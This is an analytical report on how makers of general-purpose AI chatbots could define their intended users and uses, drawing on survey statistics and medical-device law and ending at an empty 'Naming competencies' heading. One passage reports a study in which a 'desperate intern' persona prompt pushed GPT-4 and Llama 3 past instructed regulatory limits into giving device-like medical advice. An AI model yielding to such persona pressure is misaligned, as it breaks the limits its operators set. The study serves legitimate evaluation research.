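# Specifying the Intended Deployment Population of General-Purpose AI Systems

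## What it means to say who an AI system is for

The intended deployment population of an AI system is the people its maker offers it to and the tasks the maker expects them to use it for. Evaluators need a statement of that population because a test gives information only about the people and situations it sampled. Survey researchers and medical device makers have long used such statements. Makers of general-purpose AI systems, which are products built on a model that can do many different tasks and not sold for a single one, rarely publish them.

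AI developers do publish broad claims about their models. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reported that the company had surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide on how its models should behave, and that they "largely agree" with the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI sets out the behaviour it wants. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as its predecessor on the company's standard evaluations, which cover its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. OpenAI's finding is about people who gave an opinion on a document, and Anthropic's is about a set of test prompts that the company chose. Both claims can be true, but neither is yet about the people who use a chatbot day to day or what they use it for.

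### Four populations in one conversation

Suppose a parent finds a rash on a two-year-old's back at ten at night, photographs it, and asks a chatbot whether it can wait until morning. The parent belongs to the user population, the people who actually use the system. The child belongs to the affected population, everyone the system's outputs affect, including people who never use it. The photograph and the typed question are the input, and an evaluator can also treat all inputs of that kind as a population. Other people, perhaps paediatricians who wrote a scoring guide or paid raters who picked the better of two replies, have decided what a good answer looks like. They are the reference population, the people whose judgements or values an evaluation uses as its standard.

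Conversations like this one are common. *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's chatbot from January 2026. In about one in seven of the conversations on symptoms or existing conditions, the user was asking on behalf of someone else, such as a child, a partner or an ageing parent. Infant and child health was among the five most common topics in questions about symptoms, at 6.8%, and such questions became more frequent in the evening and at night. The paper notes that users who ask about a dependent may give less accurate or less complete information. A test that included only questions users ask about themselves would miss this difficulty. The conversation logs don't show what happened to the child afterwards.

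People who use chatbots for health tend to be younger and have higher incomes than the public as a whole. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, found that 34% of US adults use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons, and 25% use them to work out what is causing symptoms. The 34% figure rises to 44% among adults under 30 and falls to 17% among those aged 65 and over. It is 48% among people with upper incomes and 28% among those with lower incomes. An evaluator who wants to describe users should therefore test with relatively few older people, but one who wants to describe affected people may need many more, because many older people who don't use chatbots have a son or daughter who asks a chatbot about them.

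A similar problem arises with inputs, even when nobody mentions people. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. *New Report*, from NIST, the US government's standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly those questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Suppose a chatbot correctly answers 80 of 100 questions about rashes. Its benchmark accuracy is 80%, and the only remaining uncertainty is whether it would give the same answers on another run. For generalized accuracy, the 100 questions are themselves a sample. The usual standard error is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of questions, which here is 0.4/10, or 4 percentage points, so the 95% interval is roughly 72% to 88%. NIST compared 22 language models in this way and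 found that some pairs may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Even the wider figure covers only questions similar to those in the benchmark. If the photographs came from a dermatology textbook, the figure applies only to textbook photographs. No interval computed from them can show how well the chatbot does on blurred pictures that a parent took under a bedside lamp.

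The reference population is the one that writers on alignment most often leave vague. Alignment in this literature means making a model behave as its developers, its users or the public want. For *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) narrowed 37,260 abstracts from a large archive of language-technology papers to 281 on the social side of alignment, then labelled each by the behaviour it aimed for. The most frequent label was "underspecified". This result relies on titles and abstracts, so some of those papers may be clearer in their full text. But Dönmez and Falenska also read some of the papers closely and found that authors frequently underdefine the population whose values or preferences are at stake.

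### Target, frame, sample, validation

Survey statisticians have plain terms for most of this. Statistics Canada's guidelines, *Coverage and frames*, define the target population as the set of units someone wants information about. For an AI evaluation, the units may be people or inputs. The sampling frame is the list or other source that identifies those units and gives access to them, and the sample is the part of the frame that the investigator draws. Units missing from the frame cannot be selected, and the resulting difference between statistics for the frame and statistics for the target population is called coverage error.

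The survey behind the health figures above shows how much detail a careful organisation records. According to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), the target population was people aged 18 and over living in the United States outside institutions. Pew drew its sample from a standing panel, which it has recruited since 2018 through a Postal Service address file that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. It selected 4,069 panel members, of whom 3,488 responded. It included extra Asian respondents to get precise estimates for a small group, then weighted them back to their true share of the population. Interviews were in English and Spanish only, which is why Kikuchi and colleagues warn that their figure for Asian adults, 56% of whom use chatbots for health, represents English speakers. The two-year-old with the rash is outside the target population. This is not a flaw in a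 survey of adults, but it means the survey can count parents who ask about their children without describing the children themselves.

Chat logs are a different kind of sampling frame. Costa-Gomes and colleagues sampled conversations, not people, so a parent who asked twenty times in January had twenty times as many chances of being selected as a parent who asked once. They excluded enterprise, educational and commercial accounts, and their sample also missed anyone who had tried the chatbot in December and given up on it. An evaluator who drew 500 rash photographs from such logs would have a decent sample of what current consumer users send, which is narrower than what worried parents would like to ask.

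"External validation" comes from medicine, where researchers build models that predict a patient's risk from a few measurements. Internal validation checks a model on the data used to build it and corrects for the overly good results this tends to give. External validation tests the finished model on people or sites that played no part in building it. In an example from *Targeted validation* (Sperrin, Riley and colleagues, 2022), the internal correction lowered the score of a model for muscle injuries in elite footballers from 0.64 to 0.59, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Results on separate data can be much worse, and *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* warns that this often happens even when the new patients come from the same population.

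The new data must also come from the kind of patients and setting the model is meant for. Sperrin and colleagues discuss a model that predicts heart attacks among emergency patients with chest pain. Its developers built it at one Manchester hospital and tested it at others in the city. If a London hospital wants to adopt it, someone has to test it on London patients, even though the model hasn't changed. Researchers also tested it in Australia and New Zealand, but those results offer little evidence for a British hospital. Sperrin and colleagues therefore propose that nobody should describe a model as "validated" without adding for whom and in what setting. They call the difference between the tested patients and the intended patients a "validation gap", which an evaluator can describe and sometimes narrow by reweighting.

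Medical statisticians disagree about how much external validation a prediction model needs. Sperrin and colleagues hold that a large development dataset that already represents the intended patients can make external validation unnecessary. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that no model is ever permanently validated, because patients and measurement procedures vary from place to place and change over time. Sperrin and colleagues' position is of little help for a general-purpose chatbot because it applies only when the development data represent the intended population. The text from which a language model learns is not a sample of the questions any particular group asks, such as parents' questions about rashes.

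### Why a skin classifier comes with a test and a chatbot does not

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) traces the difficulty to how developers build the two kinds of system. Developers of a task-specific system start from a task, which they express as example inputs, each paired with the answer that counts as correct. A skin classifier might learn from photographs of skin, each with a dermatologist's diagnosis. Its developers keep some of the photographs back, run the finished classifier on them and count how often its answers match the diagnoses. Because the test and training photographs come from the same set, the test measures what the developers trained the classifier to do.

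Wang and colleagues derive three properties from this. Evaluations of such a system can be targeted, because its objective determines what to measure. They can be well scoped, because the evaluator can define the allowed inputs (only photographs of skin, for example) and cover them. They can also be reproducible, because a second evaluator with the same inputs, outputs and metrics should get the same result.

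A general-purpose model lacks that starting point. It learns by predicting missing words in huge quantities of text, which is not what the parent wants from it. Without a specific task to measure, evaluators test broad capabilities such as reasoning or language understanding, often through multiple-choice questions. Wang and colleagues judge the link between those scores and performance on real tasks to be "often quite tenuous". The model's scope is not fixed either, because the parent can send a photograph, a paragraph about the child's week at nursery, or both, and can follow up with a question about antihistamine doses. Results are also harder to reproduce, because the instructions and additional training that a company adds to a model can change its behaviour markedly, even on what looks like the same task. Two evaluators who test nominally the same model on rashes through different apps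 may therefore get different results that are both correct.

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, goes further. It argues that with narrow AI the meaning of a right answer "had been settled in advance, when the task was defined", whereas most of what people now ask of general-purpose systems has no agreed standard of success. That seems too strong in the case of the rash, because clinicians can agree fairly well on which rashes need a doctor tonight, and a panel of them could grade the chatbot's replies. But nobody has settled in advance that the chatbot is for this use. Once someone names the use, they can again set a target and a scope, and if they also keep the app and its settings constant, they can run a repeatable test.

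Defining a system's task clearly does not define its population either. The Epic sepsis model, a hospital warning system, had a well-defined task but did much worse on new patients than its developer had reported. One review that Sperrin and colleagues cite found 35 external validations of COVID-19 models at high risk of bias because of the patients or data they used. Makers of a task-specific system still have to specify which people it is for, and makers of a general-purpose system have to specify both the task and the people.

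### Why "everyone" is not yet a specification

A company might say that its chatbot is for everyone, and OpenAI refers on its survey page to "all the people we serve". "Everyone" is clear enough as a commercial ambition, but an evaluator cannot draw a sample from it without first making several decisions that the word leaves open.

One thing to specify is how much each person counts. Suppose one chatbot answers 95% of English health questions well and 75% of those in other languages, while a second answers 88% and 84% well. About 45% of the conversations that Costa-Gomes and colleagues sampled were in English. With that share of English questions, the first chatbot scores 84.0% overall and the second 85.8%. If 90% of the questions are in English, the first scores 93.0% and the second 87.6%. Both methods give valid averages over "everyone", but they rank the chatbots in opposite orders. It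 is defensible to count each person once, to count each conversation once, or to give extra weight to the people whom a wrong answer would hurt most, and these choices lead to different results.

A specification also has to settle which uses count. In more than 40% of the Copilot conversations, users asked for general health information, while other conversations concerned insurance, paperwork or academic work. A chatbot could have a high average score on health questions and still do badly on infants' rashes, because those questions barely affect the average. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) proposes that evaluators report results separately for each combination of user, goal and context. The reasoning is sound, but the number of answers to grade grows quickly. Ten kinds of health request, four age groups and five languages make 200 combinations. At 100 questions each, which gave an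 interval of about 8 points either way in the rash example, evaluators would have to grade 20,000 answers for health alone. Someone therefore has to choose which combinations matter, and that choice is part of the specification.

Developers have begun to make such choices piecemeal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety report from October, has separate sections for users under 18, images, health, mental health and cases that users flagged. The parent's question belongs under both images and health, but not in the section on users under 18, because the minor is the patient and the user is an adult.

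The last decision is who or what to exclude. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a framework for experiments that compare people given access to AI with people who go without it, asks each study to state the population, task, organisational context and AI implementation for which its findings should hold. Such a statement implies exclusions, which can be reasonable. Baylor College of Medicine, for example, advises parents to take "anything that needs to be seen", such as a rash, to a professional because a chatbot cannot examine a child. A developer could adopt that line and declare the parent's question out of scope, much as a medical-device manufacturer is expected by law to say what its product is for and for which patients. The exclusion would define what the developer claims, but parents would still send photographs, and the developer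 would still need to decide how the chatbot should respond.

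## How medical-device law defines intended use and intended patients

In medical-device law, a product's intended use is the purpose for which its maker offers it. The maker normally writes the statement of intended use, and regulators rely on it to decide whether the product is a medical device, how much risk it carries and what evidence the maker must supply. A chatbot developer that declared questions about children's rashes out of scope would be making a similar statement. US regulators have had rules since 1952 on when to believe such statements.

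### How US law establishes intent

US law defines a medical device largely by what its maker intends. *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a paper that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) prepared for its digital health advisers, sets out the legal definition. The definition covers products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and products intended to affect the body by means other than chemical action or metabolism. It excludes software for encouraging a healthy lifestyle if the software is unrelated to disease. The same step-counting app can therefore be a consumer product when a company offers it for fitness and a medical device when offered for managing heart failure.

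Section 801.4 of title 21 of the federal regulations, which FDA last amended in 2021, sets the rule for establishing intent. eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021) defines intended use as the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for the product's labelling. "Objective" means that intent is judged from outward evidence, whatever the maker privately had in mind. That evidence can be what the maker says in labels, advertisements or conversation, how it designed the product, or the circumstances in which it distributes the product.

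FDA gave its reasons and many examples in the Federal Register (2021). A product name such as "CardioCalm" can be evidence of a claim about the heart, and a stent's size can be evidence that its maker intends a different use from the one it states. The circumstances of a sale can also be evidence. In a case about balloons of laughing gas sold in the car park of a rock concert, the court held that the sellers did not need to label or advertise the gas, because buyers already understood what it was for. In another case, a manufacturer denied that its latex gloves were for medical procedures. Its only customer bought them solely for medical use, and the court held that the gloves were devices.

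During the rulemaking, some commenters argued that only promotional claims should count as evidence of intended use. FDA replied that makers could then escape regulation by leaving out the claims or adding false disclaimers. It cited the case of a Minnesota shop that sold synthetic marijuana as incense labeled "not for human consumption," though the owners knew their customers would consume it. The judge told the jury to consider what a reasonable person would conclude from all the relevant information, and the jury convicted.

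A disclaimer is therefore evidence of intent, but other evidence can outweigh it. If a chatbot's terms of service disclaimed medical advice but its advertisements showed a parent photographing a rash, FDA could weigh the advertisements against the terms.

### What knowledge of off-label use proves

Off-label use means using an authorised product for a purpose or patient group that its authorised labelling does not cover. Clinicians in the United States may do this on their own medical judgement, and FDA generally does not interfere. The earlier version of section 801.4 required a manufacturer that knew of an unapproved use to supply adequate labelling for it. Manufacturers worried that, under this rule, merely learning how doctors used a product might give it a new intended use.

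The 2021 amendment removed that sentence and added a proviso that FDA does not regard a firm as intending an unapproved use of an authorised device "based solely on" the firm's knowledge that healthcare providers use the device in that way. One commenter asked FDA to delete "solely" because it implies that such knowledge can still count alongside other facts, but FDA kept the word to preserve that implication.

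Suppose the maker of a heart monitor for adults learns that children's hospitals use it. This knowledge alone does not show that the maker intends the monitor for children. If the maker also designs an infant-sized strap and sends sales staff to children's wards, a court could consider all these facts together. Sending doctors a safety warning about use in children would not count against the maker, because FDA does not consider such warnings relevant to intended use.

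The proviso has two limits that matter for chatbots. First, it concerns use by healthcare providers, meaning licensed professionals, and does not mention use by the public. Second, according to the Federal Register, FDA's position on knowledge does not extend to products that are not yet legally marketed for any medical use. If FDA had never authorised a chatbot, a company that knew parents were sending it photographs of rashes could not rely on the proviso. FDA would still have to establish intent from all the evidence before the chatbot counted as a device. But the company's knowledge could be part of that evidence, and an analysis of health conversations like the one by Costa-Gomes and colleagues could help show what the company knew.

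### Intended use and indications for use

Many devices reach the US market through a procedure called 510(k), after a section of the law. The maker compares its new device with one already legally on the market, called the predicate. FDA clears the new device if it has the same intended use as the predicate and is as safe and effective.

FDA's 2014 guidance distinguishes intended use from indications for use, which people often treat as synonyms. Intended use is the device's general purpose or function, while indications for use describe the disease or condition the device addresses and the patients it is meant for. For example, the intended use of surgical lasers is to cut and vaporise soft tissue, and a particular laser may have the narrower indication of removing tattoos.

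A maker can offer a scalpel for cutting tissue without naming a disease or a patient group, which FDA calls a "tool type" indication. If the maker offers it for removing a particular kind of cancerous cell, the indication is specific. A general-purpose chatbot looks most like a tool-type device, but the comparison is imperfect because a chatbot has no single function that its maker can test, as a scalpel's maker can test cutting.

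Under the 2014 guidance, a change in patients creates a new intended use only when it raises different questions of safety and effectiveness, so that comparing the device with its predicate is no longer very meaningful. One example is a surgical device whose instructions describe use inside a body cavity, when its predicate treats only external injuries. Only about 10% of FDA's decisions that a device is not equivalent to its predicate are due to a new intended use. FDA's *General/Specific Intended Use* offers no "bright line rule" for when a specific indication alters a general one, to let reviewers weigh public health considerations in each case.

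Indications also have to be precise about combinations of patient characteristics. Insulet's SmartAdjust technology, which adjusts insulin doses automatically, was originally indicated for people aged two and over with type 1 diabetes. FDA later expanded the indications to include type 2 diabetes, but only for people aged 18 and over, so they cover a ten-year-old with type 1 diabetes but not one with type 2. Separate lists of ages and conditions would miss this distinction, as would a test report that gave results for "children" and for "type 2 diabetes" but not for children with type 2 diabetes.

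### The EU and UK definitions

European law uses the term "intended purpose". Article 2(12) of the EU's Medical Device Regulation defines it by what the manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions, in promotional or sales material, and in its clinical evaluation, which is its assessment of the clinical data on the device. Including the clinical evaluation ties the advertised use to the use for which the company has assembled evidence. The instructions must also identify the intended users and patient groups.

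The EU definition refers to the manufacturer's own documents and statements. Unlike the US rule, it does not list the product's design or the circumstances of its sale as separate evidence. British practice is similar. According to the law firm Bristows' article *New MHRA guidance on regulation of ambient voice technology*, software has a medical purpose if the claims in its instructions, labelling and promotional material give it one. The MHRA guidance covers Great Britain, while Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation.

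The UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), expects an intended purpose to state what the software does, who uses it, for which patients, in what setting, and how its outputs should influence decisions. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* includes this last element in its summary of the concept. Two apps for skin photographs show why this element matters. Both may photograph the same children at home, but one stores the pictures for a dermatologist to examine, while the other tells a parent that the child does not need a doctor. A mistake by the second is much more likely to delay treatment.

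A vague intended-purpose statement can breach the rules. MHRA's *Crafting an intended purpose in the context of software* (2023) treats an inadequate definition as a potentially serious failure, for instance when it leaves users without the information they need to use the software safely. Ambiguity also makes clinical evidence harder to gather, because researchers cannot recruit the right patients if nobody has specified them. NHS's *Writing the intended purpose statement for software medical devices* advises that a statement is probably unsuitable if the maker will not be able to produce clinical evidence for its specifics. The MHRA encourages makers to publish the statement but does not require it.

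### What follows from the statement

A device's intended use helps to determine its risk class. The US has three classes and the UK has four (I, IIa, IIb and III), with the strictest requirements in Class III. In the US, a device with a new intended use cannot go through 510(k), and by law it automatically falls into Class III. The maker then needs premarket approval, which requires showing independently that the device is safe and effective. If the device is eligible, the maker can instead ask FDA to classify it as a new type through the De Novo route.

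A 510(k) applicant can rely partly on FDA's earlier conclusion that the predicate device was safe and effective, and may need only to compare the two devices' specifications, materials and technology. The more the new device differs from the predicate in ways that could affect safety or effectiveness, the more evidence the applicant needs.

FDA also considers different evidence of intent before and after clearance. Under FDA's *Determination of Intended Use for 510(k) Devices* (2002), reviewers generally take the intended use from the maker's proposed labelling. But if people are reasonably likely to use the device for something else and that use could cause harm, the director of the reviewing office can make clearance conditional on a warning or other limitation in the labelling. After clearance, FDA can draw on much broader evidence, as FDA Law Blog's *Proposed Changes to the Device Intended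 Use Regulation* (2017) explains. A maker can therefore obtain clearance for a narrow use based on its proposed labelling and still face enforcement later if it promotes a broader one.

Later changes can require another review. In the United States, a maker must file a new submission for a major change in intended use, or for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Similarly, a maker needs authorisation before unlocking a software function that FDA left out of its review because it was locked. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual & Digital Health Digest* (2026) reports that FDA sent a warning letter in 2026 over unauthorised software changes to a patient monitoring device. In the UK, according to NHS guidance, if an independent body approved a device, that body must review any change to the device's intended purpose. It may reassess the documentation if the change alters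 the balance of risk and benefit.

### UpDoc's diabetes software, field by field

UpDoc is an app that helps people with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. FDA cleared it on December 23, 2025 (K253281). In June 2026, the company announced that UpDoc was the first cleared medical software to use patient-facing large language models, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). However, the clearance documents refer to a conversational "UpDoc Agent" with voice and chat but never mention a language model, and FDA (2025) lists the product in its database as a drug dose calculator.

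FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc contains most of what an evaluator would want in a statement of intended use. Its intended-use field only refers the reader to the indications. The entries below also draw on the clearance letter and the company's summary, which FDA (2025) published together.

| Field | Entry for UpDoc |
|---|---|
| Function | Gives patients insulin instructions based on a treatment plan from their healthcare provider |
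| Condition | Type 2 diabetes |
| Patients | People aged 18 and over with a diagnosis |
| Exclusion | Patients with type 1 diabetes |
| Users | Patients, and trained healthcare providers |
| Setting | Healthcare settings and homes |
| Access | Prescription only |
| Inputs | Blood glucose, meals, symptoms and insulin taken, by keypad, voice, chat or a linked glucose monitor |
| Effect on decisions | The provider sets the insulin, dose limits, adjustment rules and glucose targets, and the software calculates the next dose from them |
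| Predicate | d-Nav, an earlier insulin dose calculator for adults with type 2 diabetes |
| Clinical studies | None |

Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, explains that the language model in this design handles only the conversation, while a fixed algorithm sets the dose. A provider enters the starting dose, the maximum dose and the rules for adjustment. The patient then tells the app the morning's glucose reading, and the algorithm applies the provider's rules. It changes a dose by no more than 20% unless the provider has chosen another limit. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

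This makes much of the software easy to test, because a tester can work out the correct dose for any plan and set of readings and compare it with the app's answer. The conversation is harder to test. If a patient said "115" and the app recorded 150, the algorithm would follow the rules correctly but use the wrong reading.

UpDoc supplied no clinical trial. Its evidence was software tests, cybersecurity tests and a usability study with clinicians and with adults with type 2 diabetes who varied in their experience with technology and their skill in managing their diabetes. FDA concluded that the participants were representative of the intended users. However, its summary does not give the number of participants or break them down by age or language, so a reader cannot check how well they represented, for example, people over 75.

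FDA also approved a plan under which UpDoc can make certain future changes without a new submission. The plan covers changes to the default settings and interface, new insulin products, additional dosing features and new ways of entering data. Each change must pass all the automated tests and leave the dosing logic deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same dose. Data from any new source must match manually entered values exactly.

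The plan lists additional languages, such as Spanish and Mandarin, among the interface changes. A Mandarin version would bring in patients who could not use the app in English, but the indications would stay the same because they specify age and diagnosis, not language. UpDoc could therefore widen its user population under the existing clearance. The plan requires usability evaluations in proportion to the risk, and for a conversational app these should include speakers of the new language. Extending the app to teenagers or to people with type 1 diabetes would fall outside the plan and very probably need a new submission.

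### Known weaknesses of the doctrine

Makers can word a product's intended use to keep it outside the definition of a device. According to FDA's 2025 paper for its advisers, there are tens of thousands of mental health apps. Most of those on sale are consumer wellness apps that FDA has not reviewed. By the time of that paper, FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, none of them for mental health. Yet more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide, according to an OpenAI disclosure cited by Steptoe.

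The objective test of intent is meant to prevent makers from avoiding regulation through careful wording, but it has practical limits. If a maker never applies for clearance, FDA has to build its case after the product is in use. Many of the precedents FDA cites also concern sellers whose customers nearly all wanted the same thing, such as laughing gas at a concert. People use a general-purpose chatbot for thousands of purposes, so the fact that some of them ask about rashes is weaker evidence of what the company intends, even if millions do.

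Off-label use is common, so the patients clinicians treat can differ from those named on the label. A doctor who prescribed SmartAdjust to an adult with type 2 diabetes before FDA expanded its indications would have been using it off-label. An evaluator who read only the original indications would have had no reason to include such a patient in a test. UpDoc requires a prescription, so a clinician at least judges whether the software suits the patient, but no one makes that judgment before a parent uses a chatbot.

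A regulator can also clear a device for people on whom it has not been tested in a trial. UpDoc's indications cover both a 19-year-old with a recent diagnosis and an 85-year-old who has used insulin for decades. A reasonable defence is that a new trial might have added little about the dose calculation, because the predicate already had the same intended use and a provider sets the dosing rules for each patient. This defence is weaker for voice and chat, which d-Nav did not have. For those features, the case for including the 85-year-old rests on the usability study and the software tests. Clearance can therefore leave the kind of "validation gap" that Sperrin and colleagues describe.

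FDA warns in *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) that uncertainty about the limits of a generative AI device's output can make the bounds of its intended use hard to confirm. FDA may then struggle to assign a risk class and decide which requirements apply. UpDoc largely avoided this difficulty by keeping the language model out of dosing decisions. A product whose model chose the dose would need evidence about the model's decisions across all the patients named in its indications.

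## Writing an intended-use statement for a general-purpose model

The maker of an insulin calculator can state in a few lines what the product does and for whom. This is harder for a general-purpose chatbot, because people can type almost anything into it and get almost anything back. At a November 2024 meeting of the FDA's digital health advisers, agency scientist Aldo Badano listed defining a product's intended use among the scientific challenges of generative AI because the technology's inputs and outputs are open-ended, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists.

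A maker can write the statement in four main ways: by listing the functions the product is for, excluding the uses it does not support, describing what people already do with it, or naming competencies it has to show in tests. The table uses invented wording to apply each one to the parent who asks about a child's rash.

| Kind of statement | Possible wording | What an evaluator could test |
|---|---|---|
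| Permitted functions | "Explains common childhood rashes and tells parents how soon to seek care" | Whether the explanations and the advice on urgency are right |
| Excluded uses | "Not for diagnosis or treatment" | Whether the chatbot ever names a diagnosis or recommends a treatment |
| Observed use | "Parents often ask about rashes, especially in the evening" | How well the chatbot answers a sample of those questions |
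| Competencies | "Recognises signs of an emergency and responds to them promptly" | Whether the chatbot flags emergencies, and after how many messages |

### Listing permitted functions

A list of functions is most useful to an evaluator, because each item is a task with inputs and a standard of success. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include device makers and AI developers, favours this approach for medical products in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). It wants tests of specific clinical tasks, such as gathering information from a patient or recognising when someone needs more urgent care, and wants evaluators to report where a system performs unreliably.

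The words in the list can determine whether a product is a medical device. In February 2026 the MHRA held a workshop on the intended purpose of products built on large language models, as part of AI Airlock, its programme for trying out the regulation of AI devices. The published report records the views of delegates from industry, medicine, regulation and patient groups, not MHRA policy. Delegates picked out verbs that tend to imply a medical purpose, including "assess", "diagnose", "screen" and "reduce". They also thought context could matter more than any single word. Advice to walk 10,000 steps a day is usually lifestyle advice, but delegates felt it could be medical advice when a product gives it to patients on obesity medication.

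Two companies brought cases that were difficult because of a function they might add later. Numan, a digital healthcare provider, offers its AI health coach, Nu, as a wellness tool and planned to have it explain users' own blood test results. Delegates thought Nu would approach the boundary once it used an individual's medical data to manage, diagnose or treat a condition, or once Numan claimed that it did. TORTUS makes software that transcribes medical consultations and turns them into notes and letters, and has declared it a Class I device, the lowest-risk class. The company asked when documentation becomes decision support, which would probably move the product into a higher class. A summary that leaves out small talk is plainly documentation, but suggesting what the symptoms might mean would be closer to giving the doctor a second opinion.

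A language model can still do things that are not on a list of intended uses. A company that lists "explains common rashes" has to build the product so that it does not also calculate antihistamine doses, or the list will be inaccurate. Delegates at the MHRA workshop suggested restricting replies to predefined uses, but they recognised that companies could lose users as a result. Users who run into the restrictions may switch from the tested product to an untested general-purpose chatbot that has none. The delegates proposed that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice altogether. That would protect regulated products from competition, but it would also take general health information away from people who have no easy alternative.

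The list would also be impractically long for a general-purpose product. A company can more realistically write one for a separate health mode, or for the uses it has tested, and say that every other use is untested. This is less than a full specification, but it stops readers from assuming that a use works because the list doesn't mention it.

### Excluding uses

Companies exclude uses in several ways. In a disclaimer, the company tells users what the product is not for. Users accept the terms of a usage policy, and the company can suspend those who break them. A guardrail changes the product, for example by blocking replies that name a disease. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 barred people from using its services to provide tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. That rule fits a start-up selling diagnoses better than a parent asking about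 a child, and it does not determine what the chatbot replies to either of them.

Exclusions have advantages. A company can rule out an untested use in one line, some users will heed it, and an evaluator can check how often the product complies with it.

Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested whether instructions could keep a language model within legal limits. US law exempts some clinical decision support software from medical device regulation. Under the FDA guidance then in force, software lost the exemption if it gave specific directives or supported time-critical decisions. The researchers gave GPT-4 and Llama 3 the FDA's criteria and told them to stay within the exemption. In some runs they added examples of advice that met the criteria and advice that did not. They then asked the models for help with preventive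 care and with emergencies in several medical specialities.

On preventive care, all the models' final replies stayed within the exemption. In emergencies, 100% of GPT-4's replies and 52% of Llama 3's contained device-like advice, such as a specific diagnosis or treatment. Adding the examples did not change these overall rates. The researchers also tried a "desperate intern" prompt, in which the user posed as a junior doctor in urgent need of help. GPT-4 then gave device-like advice in 80% of replies with only the criteria and in 68% with the examples as well. For Llama 3, adding the examples seems to have raised the rate from 36% to 76%.

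These rates should not be applied to current products, because both models are old and the researchers repeated each scenario only a few times. Still, the study tested an instruction to the model, which is a stronger form of exclusion than a disclaimer to the user, and the instruction failed in the situations where a mistake could do the most harm. Some of the device-like advice, such as aspirin for a suspected heart attack, was suitable for a bystander, and a chatbot that refused to help in an emergency could be more dangerous than one that broke the rule. A blanket exclusion of medical advice can therefore be both ineffective and undesirable.

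The same issue arises with ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. Users can upload their health records, and OpenAI promises to help them understand test results and prepare for appointments. It also says in its announcement that the product "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment". *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, a commentary from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center for health law, argues that this sentence does not settle whether the product is a medical device. Section 801.4 allows FDA to consider a product's design and distribution as well as the company's claims. The commentary argues that people will foreseeably ask ChatGPT Health about a lingering cough or a strange blemish to avoid the cost of a doctor, and that if OpenAI has not built guardrails to stop them, this is a design choice and therefore evidence of intent.

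A serious objection to that last step is that if failing to block a use showed an intention to support it, a general-purpose product would be intended for nearly everything it can do. A search engine could be a medical device because people look up their symptoms. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce does not discuss ChatGPT Health, but its position would lead to a more cautious result. It wants FDA to decide first, function by function, whether software meets the legal definition of a device, including Congress's statutory exclusions. It also says that neither the use of generative AI nor the presence of safeguards should decide the question alone. Explaining what a cholesterol test measures might then fall outside the definition, while telling a user to stop taking a statin would probably fall inside it.

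The Petrie-Flom commentary is convincing on disclaimers. Its argument that ChatGPT Health must be a device is less convincing, partly because it assumes how people will use the product and gives no data. The case is still stronger than it would be for a search engine, because uploaded records let the product apply medical knowledge to one person. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that commercial chatbots did not fall under the FDA's purview.

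Delegates at the MHRA workshop also thought that a disclaimer such as "not a substitute for a doctor's advice" was insufficient, and that a product's actual functions and risks should determine whether it is a device. But they put a lot of weight on phrasing. They considered "You have this disease" to be medical advice, but thought "You may have this disease" left the decision to the user. That distinction looks fragile, because a parent who reads that a rash "may be" meningitis will probably act on it, and a company could add "may" to every reply without changing anything else.

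Another of the delegates' proposals would be more useful to an evaluator. A company whose product comes close to being a medical device could publish a "Disqualification Statement" explaining why it is not one and how its guardrails keep it from taking on new functions. The MHRA would not enforce these statements, because the products would not be devices. But outsiders could test the guardrails a company described, which they cannot do with a bare disclaimer.

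### Describing observed use

A company could instead start from its logs and report what people do with the product. If many parents send photographs of rashes, a statement that mentions only "general wellness" gives an evaluator a poor idea of what to test. Logs also reveal functions that nobody planned. Delegates at the MHRA workshop wanted manufacturers to monitor their own performance data and outside signals, such as customer reviews, for use beyond the intended purpose. They doubted that lay users would notice when a product was being used outside what its maker had tested, and suggested that clinicians and health services could act as "smoke detectors".

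A description of how people use a product does not establish which uses the company is prepared to take responsibility for. A company can record that people use its chatbot to cheat in exams without offering it for that purpose. Logs also underrepresent people whom the product serves badly. If a chatbot understands Bengali poorly, Bengali speakers will send it few questions, and a statement based on the logs will give Bengali little weight, which makes the poor performance harder to notice.

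Companies also have a legal reason to leave usage data out of the statement, because figures on medical use can count towards evidence of intent. Publishing supported uses and observed uses under separate headings would partly solve this. Evaluators could then identify uses that are observed but not supported, which would be the obvious candidates for new tests, new guardrails or a clearer warning.

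### Naming competencies

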